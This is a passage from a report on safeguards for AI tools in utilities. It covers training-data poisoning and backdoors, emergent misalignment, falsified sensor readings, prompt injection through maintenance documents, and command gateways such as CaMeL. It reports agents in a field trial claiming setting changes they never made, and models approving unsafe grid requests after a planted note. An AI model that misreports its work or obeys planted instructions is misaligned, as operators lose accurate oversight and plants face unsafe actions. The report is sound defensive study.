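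The figure of 250 documents does not apply to every attack. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this with backdoors in AI agents. In models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, attacks using 250 documents had a success rate of zero after this training. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, hundreds of times higher, about 20% of cases still had at least one successful attack in 32 tries.

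*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a subtler attack, which planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. Later training weakened this attack too. About 40% of the effect survived instruction tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% survived in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Producing gibberish on cue may be one of the easiest behaviours to plant. An operator worried about an unsafe switching instruction should not count on a huge training set as a defence in itself, or treat 250 as the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs.

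All these experiments used language models, so the near-constant number may not hold for a small model trained on sensor readings. Poisoning can still affect such models, and rare faults are an easy target. The 20 pumps in the earlier example produce 525,600 hourly readings in three years, but the detector learns the bearing fault from only eight cases. Relabelling four of them as healthy would remove half the evidence. Adding more normal data would not make up for this, but signed revisions would show who changed the labels.

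### Removing knowledge from a language model

Developers can also filter pretraining data to keep a model from learning something dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. The stricter filter deleted all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back.

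The filtered models scored near chance on questions about the removed material when they had to judge each possible answer separately, with no measurable loss of general ability. To try to restore the missing knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science over 10,000 steps, but the models still had much less of it than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which were added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

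The models trained on filtered data still answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. A further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A utility would face the same problem if it chose a language model that never learned how to defeat a safety interlock, then connected it to manuals that explain the wiring. The model would gain that knowledge as soon as it opened the right manual.

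O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data keeps a model from learning precise knowledge but not from developing general tendencies, such as willingness to go along with a harmful request. They base this partly on other studies, in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it removed were harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies removing individual tokens instead, since unwanted passages often appear in useful documents. Even the 2% that a filter misses can matter for poisoning. An attacker who planted 12,500 documents would get 250 past a filter that caught 98% of them, and could plant far fewer if the documents didn't resemble what the filter was built to catch.

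Small prediction models need no such filter, because engineers choose every column of data that goes in. But leaving out a column may not hide the information in it. A model that is never given the production schedule might be able to infer it from the plant's power use.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Few utilities will pretrain a language model, but some may fine-tune one on their own records. An unexpected risk of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that it gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they produced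 interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. In the completion from the secure-code copy of a large DeepSeek model, the speaker ended the friendship. In the insecure-code copy's completion, the speaker threatened the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

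The bad behaviour usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. This suggests that a utility could guard against the behaviour with little effort by saving copies of the model during fine-tuning and testing each one on unrelated questions.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, also found the effect in smaller models. It fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. Each score is the rise in bad behaviour divided by the largest rise possible. A model that misbehaved in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% after would score (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for a 27-billion-parameter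 Qwen model to 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, with no clear link to size.

None of these models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the benchmark can't confirm or refute a stronger effect above 200 billion. It does show that choosing a small model is not a reliable precaution. The extreme scores may be less reliable than the others. The Ministral model lost general ability during fine-tuning, which may have inflated its score, and the fine-tuning method may have barely altered the Qwen model because of its unusual design.

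The content of the answers seems to matter more than the act of fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues trained matching copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these scored near zero. A utility that fine-tunes on old maintenance logs should therefore worry about entries that record bad practice, such as bypassing an interlock to finish a shift on time. The experiments did not use such logs, so the size of the risk is a guess. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is brittle and depends on the mix of data, which makes it even harder to predict. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting misalignment from the training data before training begins. Some of its datasets consist of bad examples chosen because an automated monitor missed them, so a quick screening of the logs may not be enough.

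Approval tests also need to cover a broad range of behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight original questions and found that 68% of the pairs differed substantially in at least one type of behaviour, most often deception. A model could therefore pass a test based on a single safety score even if it had become much more likely to mislead an operator.

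Emergent misalignment in this sense cannot occur in a small prediction model, because the model returns only a number or a label and has no wider behavior that training could corrupt. The nearest equivalent is a fault detector that gets worse at spotting worn bearings after engineers retrain it to spot leaking seals. Engineers can catch this by rerunning the old bearing tests before they approve the update.

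## How are the inputs of a running AI tool limited?

Most prediction models return an answer whatever readings they receive. A dosing model whose training data covered water between 2 and 22 °C will still calculate a dose if a broken thermometer reads 85 °C. Engineers therefore put ordinary software between the live data and the model to keep the model from acting outside its operating domain.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe a typical arrangement in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. Their tool forecasts how leaking hydrogen would spread through a closed compartment while a ship refuels. An input guard first checks the readings for missing values, wrong formats and signals that have gone flat, using rules written by a human expert. A separate monitor then looks for readings unlike the training data. The paper reports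 the accuracy of the forecasts but not the performance of the guard or the monitor, so it is evidence of good design practice, not evidence that these checks work.

### Range and rate of change

A range check compares each reading with a minimum and a maximum. Two sets of limits are useful, one for physically plausible readings and one for the model's domain. River water at 85 °C is physically implausible and points to a broken thermometer, which someone should repair. Water at 24 °C may be real but is outside the model's domain, so the model should stop giving advice until the water cools.

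Range checks raise few false alarms, but they miss many false readings. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) added false readings to records from a real sodium test loop with 143 data channels and a simulated chemical plant with 53. The false readings followed nine patterns, such as slow sensor drift, at four levels of severity. On the sodium loop, a plain limit alarm never went off during normal operation, but its median detection rate was zero at the three milder levels and 11% at the most severe. The rates were low partly because the test kept the milder false readings within each channel's permitted range, as a careful attacker would.

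A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the ones just before it. If a river has never warmed by more than 0.5 °C in an hour, a jump of 3 °C in a minute probably means a sensor fault. Each channel needs its own limit. In Blakely's simulated plant, the limits differed by a factor of about 5,000 between channels, partly because the channels used different units.

The check also needs a lower limit, because a healthy sensor always shows some noise and a frozen one shows none. One of Blakely's detectors, which scored readings by how fast they were changing, gave frozen sensors lower anomaly scores than healthy ones. It also did no better than chance when every reading shifted by the same amount, since the differences between successive readings didn't change. A detector that compared levels caught the frozen sensors easily.

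### Agreement between sensors

Physics links many of the readings in a plant, and an agreement check tests these relationships. For example, two flow meters on the same unbranched pipe should give nearly the same reading, and a filling tank should have more water entering than leaving.

*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) describes three agreement rules for Purdue University's research reactor. One rule calculates the percentage change in the neutron count over the last second and compares it with a separate reading of the rate of change. If the two differ by more than 2 percentage points for two seconds in a row, the rule flags the data as false. For example, if the count fell from 10,000 to 9,700 in one second while the rate reading stayed at zero, the two rates would differ by 3 points.

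The team then spliced readings from real shutdowns into records of steady operation, so that the reactor appeared to shut down while it was still at high power. A forecasting model flagged suspicious readings, and the table shows the share of those that broke each rule.

| Falsified readings | Count against its rate of change | Rate of change against rod movement | Rod position against rod movement |
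| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutron count | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Count and rate of change | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Count, rate of change and three rod positions | 0% | 24.5% | 94.0% |

The count rule worked perfectly against one false signal but failed completely against two, because the two false signals came from the same real shutdown and so agreed with each other. The rod rules still worked because the signal showing whether the rods were moving was still true.

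An agreement check only compares readings with each other, so false readings can pass if they are consistent as a group. A recording of earlier operation is consistent because its readings were once real. In Blakely's tests, no family of detectors caught replayed readings on either process. Dahm and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that a common type of statistical detector raises alarms hardly more often during a replay than when there is no attack. Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small, known disturbance to the control signals and looking for its effect in the readings. An old recording would not contain that effect, but the disturbance makes control slightly worse.

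Other coordinated falsifications are easier to catch. One of Blakely's patterns changed related readings together so that the physical relationships between them still held, and the best conventional detector caught all of it at the second level of severity.

Coordinated errors can also be accidental. The level sensors at Taum Sauk were in pipes that had come loose together, so their readings would probably have agreed even though all were too low. Comparing sensors is most useful when they have separate mountings, work on different principles and send their data by different routes.

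### Distance from the training data

The checks so far need someone to write down each relationship in advance. A distance check instead learns from the training data which combinations are normal. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the list of current readings, *μ* is the list of their averages in the training data, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together.

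Take a pump's flow and its motor power, which rise and fall together with a correlation *r* of 0.9. Engineers standardise each reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. For two standardised readings *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) ÷ (1 − *r*²)

Suppose the flow is at +2 and the power at −2. Each is within three standard deviations of its average, so both pass an ordinary three-sigma check. But the squared distance is (4 + 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19 = 80. If normal readings follow a bell curve, 99.9% of them have a squared distance below about 13.8, so the pair fails. The gap between the two readings normally has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and here the gap is 4, almost nine times as large. If both readings were at +2, the squared distance would be only 4.2.

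The method gets less sensitive as engineers add readings. With 50 readings, the squared distance averages 50 in normal operation, and the 99.9% threshold is about 87. If one pair of readings contributed 20, enough to fail a check on that pair alone, and the other 48 behaved normally, the total would be about 68 and would pass. Separate checks on small groups of related readings therefore work better. Plants with distinct modes, such as summer and winter operation, also need a separate average for each mode, because a single average may describe a state that never occurs.

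### The cost of false alarms

A tool that takes one reading a minute takes 1,440 a day. With a threshold of 99.9%, and so a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each check would give about 1.4 false alarms a day, and 20 such checks would give about 29. Requiring two failures in a row would cut this to one false alarm per check about every two years if successive readings were independent. They rarely are, so the real improvement is smaller. The requirement also delays every genuine alarm by a minute.

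The false alarm rate can also rise sharply after installation. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the squared Mahalanobis distance to the prediction errors of five detectors on three industrial testbeds. It set each threshold at the 99th percentile of normal training data, so about 1% of normal readings should have triggered an alarm. On a water treatment testbed, four of the detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings, while the fifth flagged 1.3%. At one reading a minute, a 78% rate means more than 1,100 false alarms a day instead of about 14.

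Engineers can recalibrate the check on recent readings, but if those readings include an attack, the check may then treat the attack as normal. This partly happened to some recalibrated checks with a ten-hour attack in the water treatment data. Shi and colleagues got better results by first screening for distances that had stayed high for most of the recording. Recalibration improved detection in four of the seven cases the screen picked out and worsened it in all eight cases it did not. The screen used the whole recording after the event, so a control room would need a version that uses only the data recorded so far.

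### How well the detectors work

Blakely's study gives the most useful recent figures because it fixed the false-alarm rate in advance at 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds. It compared 11 detectors, including long-established statistical methods and neural networks. At the second level of severity, the best statistical detector caught every falsified reading in six of seven patterns on the simulator and seven of nine on the real plant. The best neural network caught at least 90% in two patterns on the simulator, but never more than 12% on the plant. Even with the best statistical method, detection of an artificial oscillation in flow fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the plant.

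These figures somewhat overstate performance because they use the best detector for each pattern, which an operator could not choose in advance, and because the test period lay inside the training period. More than 96% of the plant record's segments showed steady operation, and none showed a start-up or shutdown, conditions in which Blakely would expect neural networks to do relatively better. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) supports the warning about simulators. Blakely reports that it tested 30 methods and found average scores on real pilot plants far below those usually published for simulated data.

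The forecasting model in the Purdue study flagged about 81% of the seconds with falsified readings. It also flagged about 0.8% of normal seconds, or roughly 46 seconds in an average 94-minute run. Most of its misses came at the start of each falsification, when the false readings were still close to the true ones.

Results on unfamiliar data in general are weaker. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on half the categories in each of 13 general datasets, such as recordings of gestures, and tested whether detectors could recognise the other half as unfamiliar. Most methods did poorly. With the best of seven ways of varying the training data, detectors scored an unfamiliar example as stranger than a familiar one 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods that modelled the network's internal calculations did better. For learned controllers,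 *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found that the best detector had to flag 38% of normal readings to catch 95% of anomalies. At one reading a minute, that would be about 540 false alarms a day.

Distance checks are therefore worth having for steady processes, but an operator shouldn't assume they will catch every unfamiliar condition. The operator should also measure the false-alarm rate on the plant's own data before relying on the checks.

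### Documents as inputs

The input to a running language model is mostly text. When an operator asks an assistant about a transformer alarm, the software typically searches a document store, copies the most relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. This step is called retrieval. The model receives its instructions, the question and the passages as one sequence of tokens, and nothing reliably prevents it from treating text in a passage as an instruction. This makes prompt injection possible. For example, someone could write in a maintenance ticket that the assistant should leave a certain warning out of its summaries.

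Text has no equivalent of a three-sigma limit, and a document with one planted sentence can look like any other. The main precaution is to let the assistant retrieve only from approved documents, which is easier for some sources than for others.

| Source | How harmful text could enter | A reasonable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment manuals | An altered copy replaces the genuine one | An engineer approves each edition, and the software checks its hash |
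| Maintenance tickets | Many employees and contractors can write them | The assistant retrieves selected fields or reviewed tickets only |
| Vendor notices | An attacker takes over a supplier's account or website | Staff confirm each notice through a second channel before adding it |

Reviewers should read the text that the software extracts, because a file may contain words that are invisible on the page. They also need to withdraw old editions of documents, since a switching procedure that was correct last year may be dangerous after a change to the network. It also helps to keep collections small by leaving out documents that a tool's task does not require, such as switching procedures for an assistant that plans pump maintenance.

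Delays in approval can be a hazard. If a vendor warns of a dangerous relay setting and the review takes three days, the assistant will give outdated advice until the review is done. Urgent notices should go straight to the engineers in the meantime.

In a grid scenario from the CSIRO review by Thapa and colleagues, an assistant retrieves information from engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor notices and internal procedures. An attacker could compromise any of these sources, or get in through another documentation channel or an update to the model. In the scenario, a compromised source leads the assistant to recommend an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it.

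An action based on false information may strain neighbouring systems without breaking any single component, by changing protection settings or assumptions about which generators will run. Other tools may then reuse the same false information, which delays containment and makes recovery harder.

Approved retrieval would help if the attacker had altered a vendor notice and the reviewer caught the change. It would not protect against a compromised model update. It might also miss a document that describes the wrong procedure but contains no hidden instruction. The scenario is hypothetical, so it cannot show how often such attacks would succeed. How much further harm an injected model could do depends on what other software it can command.

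### When a check fails

When an input fails a check, the tool can abstain, give its answer with a warning, or hand over to a person or a fallback controller. The choice depends mainly on whether the tool is advisory or active and on which check failed.

An advisory tool can usually abstain, because the operator still has the ordinary instruments. Flehmig and colleagues suggest rejecting forecasts outside the range where the model is competent. They had little training data for leaks above 1.0 gram per second, so they want such leaks to trigger manual supervision. An independent, AI-free emergency shutdown acts if hydrogen reaches its flammable limit. A fault in the input guard might cause an unnecessary precaution, but it could not disable the shutdown.

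A warning suits borderline cases, such as water half a degree above the training range. The tool could also warn when its estimated uncertainty is high, but engineers need to test that estimate. One version of the hydrogen model gave 95% ranges that often missed the true concentration in leaks above 0.8 grams per second. Flehmig and colleagues chose a version with wider ranges, which contained 99% of the readings in four test experiments.

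An active tool can't simply stop when an input fails, because the plant still needs a setting. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for planned NIST guidance, gives the example of AI optimisation systems that "degrade gracefully and transparently" and alert human supervisors. Suppose the cloudiness meter at a waterworks gets stuck on one reading. The dosing controller might hold its last dose for five minutes while the software tries a backup meter. If that fails too, a fallback controller could set the dose from the flow alone and alert the operator. The fallback must not depend on the failed meter. The software should wait until the readings have passed every check for, say, half an hour before returning control to the AI, so that control does not switch back and forth.

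Some data systems automatically fill gaps with the last good value or an average. This can defeat the checks, because the model receives a plausible number and nobody learns that the sensor has failed. Any substituted value should carry a label that the input guard can read.

Operators should also record how often the tool abstains. If the checks reject 5% of readings over a year, the tool is unavailable for the equivalent of 18 days. This downtime may fall mostly during storms, when operators most want help. The tool's measured error rate won't apply to those periods.

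## How is an AI tool's access to other software controlled?

An AI model produces only numbers or text. Other software has to turn that output into a database query, a work order or a new pump speed, and operators can restrict this software even when they cannot predict what the model will produce. They can give each tool only the access its job needs, and put ordinary code between the tool and anything it can command.

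### Degrees of access

The table lists five degrees of access, from least to most, for a tool that helps to maintain the pumps in a waterworks.

| Degree of access | What the tool can do | What a bad output can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exported copies | Analyse yesterday's vibration readings on a separate server | Mislead the people who read its report |
| Read-only queries | Ask the plant's archive for current readings | Also slow the network or reveal sensitive data |
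| Queued recommendations | Add "inspect pump 3" to a list that staff review | Cause harm if staff accept a bad recommendation |
| Bounded changes to settings | Change a pump's speed within fixed limits | Hold the pump at the worst speed the limits allow |
| Changes to control logic | Rewrite the PLC's program | Remove the limits themselves |

CISA suggests feeding an advisory tool's recommendations into the plant's existing change-management process, so that staff review them as they would an engineer's proposal. Where AI updates control logic, CISA wants safety thresholds, alternative sensors or points where a person can step in. Few tools should need to update control logic. A fault detector, for example, can usually work from exported copies of plant data.

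Read-only access needs limits too. In CISA's fictional example of a generator-maintenance tool, data collection may use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. Operators also have to prevent read-only access from becoming write access. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) lists this escalation among the threats to an older PLC.

### Pushing data out of the plant

CISA prefers push-based designs, in which a program inside the plant collects chosen readings and sends them on a schedule to an outside server, where the AI system reads them. The firewall then doesn't have to allow incoming connections from the AI system, a route that an intruder could also use.

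CISA also recommends brokered designs, in which an intermediary passes the data on. It advises sending only the features or summaries that the AI needs. For 20 pumps with one vibration reading a second, the plant could send each pump's hourly average and maximum, or 40 numbers an hour instead of 72,000. Data bound for business networks should pass through audited staging buffers, which hold the data and record each transfer. A one-way gateway can physically prevent data from flowing back.

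The main drawback is that the AI system receives only the data someone chose to export, and receives it late. An agent diagnosing a fault may need a reading that is not in the hourly summary. An active tool also needs a way to send commands back, which requires a command gateway.

### One request through a command gateway

Many older PLCs cannot check who sent a command. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* therefore puts the checks in a proxy on the conduit leading to the PLC. The proxy authenticates the sender and allows only commands in an authorised set. A command gateway does the same for an AI tool, but it must be the only route to the PLC, because an agent that also holds a password for the PLC can bypass the gateway.

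Suppose a pump is running at 62% of full speed and an agent requests 90%. The table shows, step by step, how a gateway with invented but plausible rules would handle the request.

| Check | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The agent has its own account, separate from staff and machine accounts | Recognised |
| Permitted commands | The agent may set the speed of pumps 3 and 4 and do nothing else | Pump 3 is on the list |
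| Value range | 40% to 95% | 90% is within range |
| Rate limit | Speed may rise by at most 5 points in any ten minutes | Cut to 67% |
| Plant state | The supply tank holds at least 1.5 metres of water, and no operator has adjusted the pump in the last half hour | 2.4 metres, no recent adjustment |
| Simulation (optional) | Predicted pipe pressure stays below 6 bar | 5.1 bar at 67% |
| Approval | An operator must approve any speed above 80% | Not needed yet |
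| Log | The gateway sets the speed, reads it back and records the request | Pump confirmed at 67% |

To reach 90%, the agent must make five more requests, for 72%, 77%, 82%, 87% and 90%. Each request goes through every check again, and the step to 82% also needs an operator's approval. The last request can take effect 50 minutes after the first. If the tank level falls below 1.5 metres after 25 minutes, the pump stays at 77%.

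Small details of the rate limit matter. A rule that allowed 5 points per request, without a time limit, would let the agent reach 90% in seconds. If the allowance reset at fixed ten-minute intervals, the agent could add 5 points just before a reset and 5 just after it. The limit should apply to the pump rather than to each agent, because three agents with 5 points each could otherwise raise its speed by 15 points. It should usually restrict only changes in the riskier direction, because a pump may need to slow down quickly.

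The gateway could also refuse the request for 90% and give the reason. Refusing is probably safer with a language model, which might otherwise continue as though the pump were at 90%. A gateway that reduces requests should at least return the actual speed.

Checking the values an agent gives a command is as important as limiting which commands it can use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which concerns agents that manage cloud software, points out that the harm often lies in a command's argument. For example, an agent allowed to change how many copies of a program are running can shut the program down by setting the number to zero. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) adds permission ceilings that no role can exceed, and hides from the model any tool that is not on the agent's list. Operators need not build all of this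 themselves, since *guardscope* (2026) describes commercial and open-source gateways that intercept an agent's tool calls, but a plant would still have to write its own rules about tank levels and pump speeds.

### A trial on a working plant

The best field evidence comes from South Korea, where Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change settings on a real air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command passed through a fixed layer of code much like the gateway above. The code checked whether the setting was on a permitted list, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then applied limits on step size, hourly change, total change and the waiting time between changes.

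In 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25. Of the refused commands, 15 named a setting that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The refusal rate is somewhat inflated because the agents had to learn from refusals which setting they could use. They still brought the temperature or humidity into its target range in 12 runs.

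The limits prevented the agent from reaching the centre of the target range in the temperature task. It had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, but the limit on total change allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C, which was enough to enter the range. One run ended early because the agent kept requesting further changes after reaching the limit.

The gateway's log proved as useful as its refusals, because in at least four runs the agents reported changes that they had not made. One agent issued no commands for three hours and ten minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with confirmed values. Operators should therefore rely on the gateway's log rather than the agent's account.

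The trial showed that an agent can do useful work inside tight limits. But it involved a single plant with slow processes, and nobody tried to attack the plant, so the trial didn't test how well the limits would hold against an attacker.

### What the state check depends on

A command can be of a permitted type and within range but still be dangerous at that moment. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested this on a simulated 14-node power grid. A random source, standing in for a manipulated language model, proposed 500 commands, of which 421 were unsafe. Checks on each command's type and range stopped none of the unsafe commands, because all were well formed. A gate that simulated each command's effect before releasing it stopped all 421, usually in under half a millisecond.

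That perfect score mostly shows that the code worked as designed, because the gate used the same grid model that defined which commands were unsafe. When the power lines' real capacity was 20% below the model's figures, the gate let through 30% of the unsafe commands.

False readings are a bigger problem if the agent and the gate share them. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations and tested requests to raise their output, all close to the voltage limit. An attacker falsified the data from the solar equipment so that voltages looked lower than they were. A gate that relied on this data approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even when it ran a standard test for bad data. A gate that also used readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter, approved 3.1% of them.

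The better gate adds the voltage rise that the request should cause to a meter's reading. Suppose the limit is 126 volts, the request should add 1.2 volts, and the falsified data gives 124.4 volts while the meter reads 125.2. The ordinary gate uses the falsified data, calculates 125.6 volts and approves the request. The better gate calculates 126.4 volts and refuses it.

The check works better when the meter reading can overrule the suspect data. When Xia instead fed the same meter readings into the calculation that estimated the grid's voltages, the falsified data largely outweighed them. That method approved 32% of the unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check, when both were calibrated to reject the same share of safe requests.

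The direct check also makes errors. It rejected 22% of safe requests, though all of these were within 1% of the limit. Attacks designed against it got 20% of unsafe requests approved. It was also weaker when the grid's records assigned a solar installation to the wrong one of the three electrical phases. In that case it approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the meters had the same wrong labels.

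Taum Sauk had a similar weakness. If a gateway had checked the pump commands there against the same loose level sensors, it would have approved them. A state check should use at least one source of information that the AI tool does not use.

### Why written instructions are not access controls

An operator could also write the rules into the language model's instructions, for example "never raise a pump by more than 5 points in ten minutes". This is easy and often works, but it only makes a forbidden request less likely, whereas a gateway enforces the rule whatever the model does. An agent that makes 200 requests a day and breaks the rule once in 1,000 requests will break it about once every five days.

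Prompt injection increases the risk. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that careful prompts and special training offer some protection but no guarantee. Filters that look for planted instructions have similar limits. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that blocked every attack in a standard set. When they rewrote the attacks using feedback on which ones succeeded, 28% got past the filter on one model.

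Xia also tested how well three Claude models behave on the simulated grid without enforcement. With no gate and no special instructions, the models did better than expected. They usually checked the meters on their own, and none of their decisions on the 174 unsafe requests with falsified data broke the voltage limit. But when Xia planted a note saying that verification was unnecessary, the smallest model approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and a larger model approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places.

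Writing the checking procedure into the prompt helped against the note but not reliably against wrong records. With mislabelled phases, violations out of 23 unsafe requests fell from four to one for the smallest model but rose from one to four and from zero to two for the other two models. These differences could be due to chance. Applying an enforced gate to the decisions the models had made without it removed seven violations and added none.

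In a further test, Xia offered two of the models the gate as an optional tool. One used it in 93% of cases and the other in 100%. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were due to errors in the gate itself. Compulsory use clearly helped only with a simple script that never used the gate voluntarily. The script caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory, although the gate then blocked all its requests. Enforcement therefore mainly protects against an agent that stops using the gate, which an operator cannot predict.

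### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A gateway checks a command after the agent has chosen it. Some designs instead prevent documents from influencing the choice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
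| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Alter the content of a call, such as the wording of a report |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for that document |
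| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Alter the values taken from the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives, and the program does the work | Alter values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence the query but not the later answer |

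The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It follows the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to find the recommended speed in a new pump manual and add it to the recommendation queue. A privileged model, which receives the request but not the manual, writes a short program. The program opens the manual, uses a quarantined model with no tools to extract the speed, and adds the speed to the queue. If someone has added "also open the drain valve" to the manual, that instruction has no effect because the program has no step for opening valves.

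The planted text could still make the quarantined model return 100% instead of 80%. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, therefore tracks where each value came from and checks that origin against security policies before each tool call. A plant's policy might allow values from documents into the recommendation queue but not into a command to a PLC. The gateway's range check would still be worth keeping.

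### Benchmark results and their cost

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office-style tasks such as paying bills and booking hotels, with attacks planted in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks. Ma and colleagues later compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall at stopping attacks, but on four of the five models it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence did.

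Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that a design that fixes the plan in advance loses little on AgentDojo because only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning, and defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measures CaMeL's effect on work closer to a plant's. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional asset-operations work, CaMeL cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve.

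CaMeL leaves a gap in systems where agents call one another. One agent may safely handle a sentence planted by an attacker as data, then include it in a message to a second agent, which treats the whole message as a trusted instruction. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, and every remaining success used this route. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It reduced successful attacks to zero, but the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

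The strongest models resisted most of these attacks even without CaMeL. The attack success rate was zero for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these results don't show the models are immune, because attacks that adapt have succeeded against every leading model tested at large scale.

CaMeL also uses more computing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), agents with CaMeL read about 1.6 times as many tokens and wrote about 35 times as many as agents without it on 17 computer tasks. Some of the increase may come from allowing the protected agents up to five attempts at each task. The total bill was $5.40, so for most plants the drop in completed tasks will matter more than the money.

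CaMeL therefore suits routine jobs with predictable steps, such as filing a weekly pump report. It suits fault diagnosis less well, because each reading affects what to check next. An operator could let a diagnostic agent plan freely with read-only access, and require a fixed plan from any agent that can change settings. The second agent should then treat the diagnostic agent's findings as data, not instructions. Otherwise, the diagnostic agent could direct changes it isn't allowed to make itself.

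Standards for controlling this access are at an early stage. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning, A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*. The draft focuses on attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December. It is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary.

### When permitted commands do harm together

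The main objection to command gateways is that permitted commands can be dangerous in combination. *SafeMCP* (2026) makes this criticism of existing safeguards, arguing that tool calls that look harmless can lead to catastrophic failures. Suppose a gateway lets an agent close either of a pump's two outlet valves for maintenance. If the agent closes both, the pump pushes against a sealed pipe and overheats, even though the gateway permitted each command.

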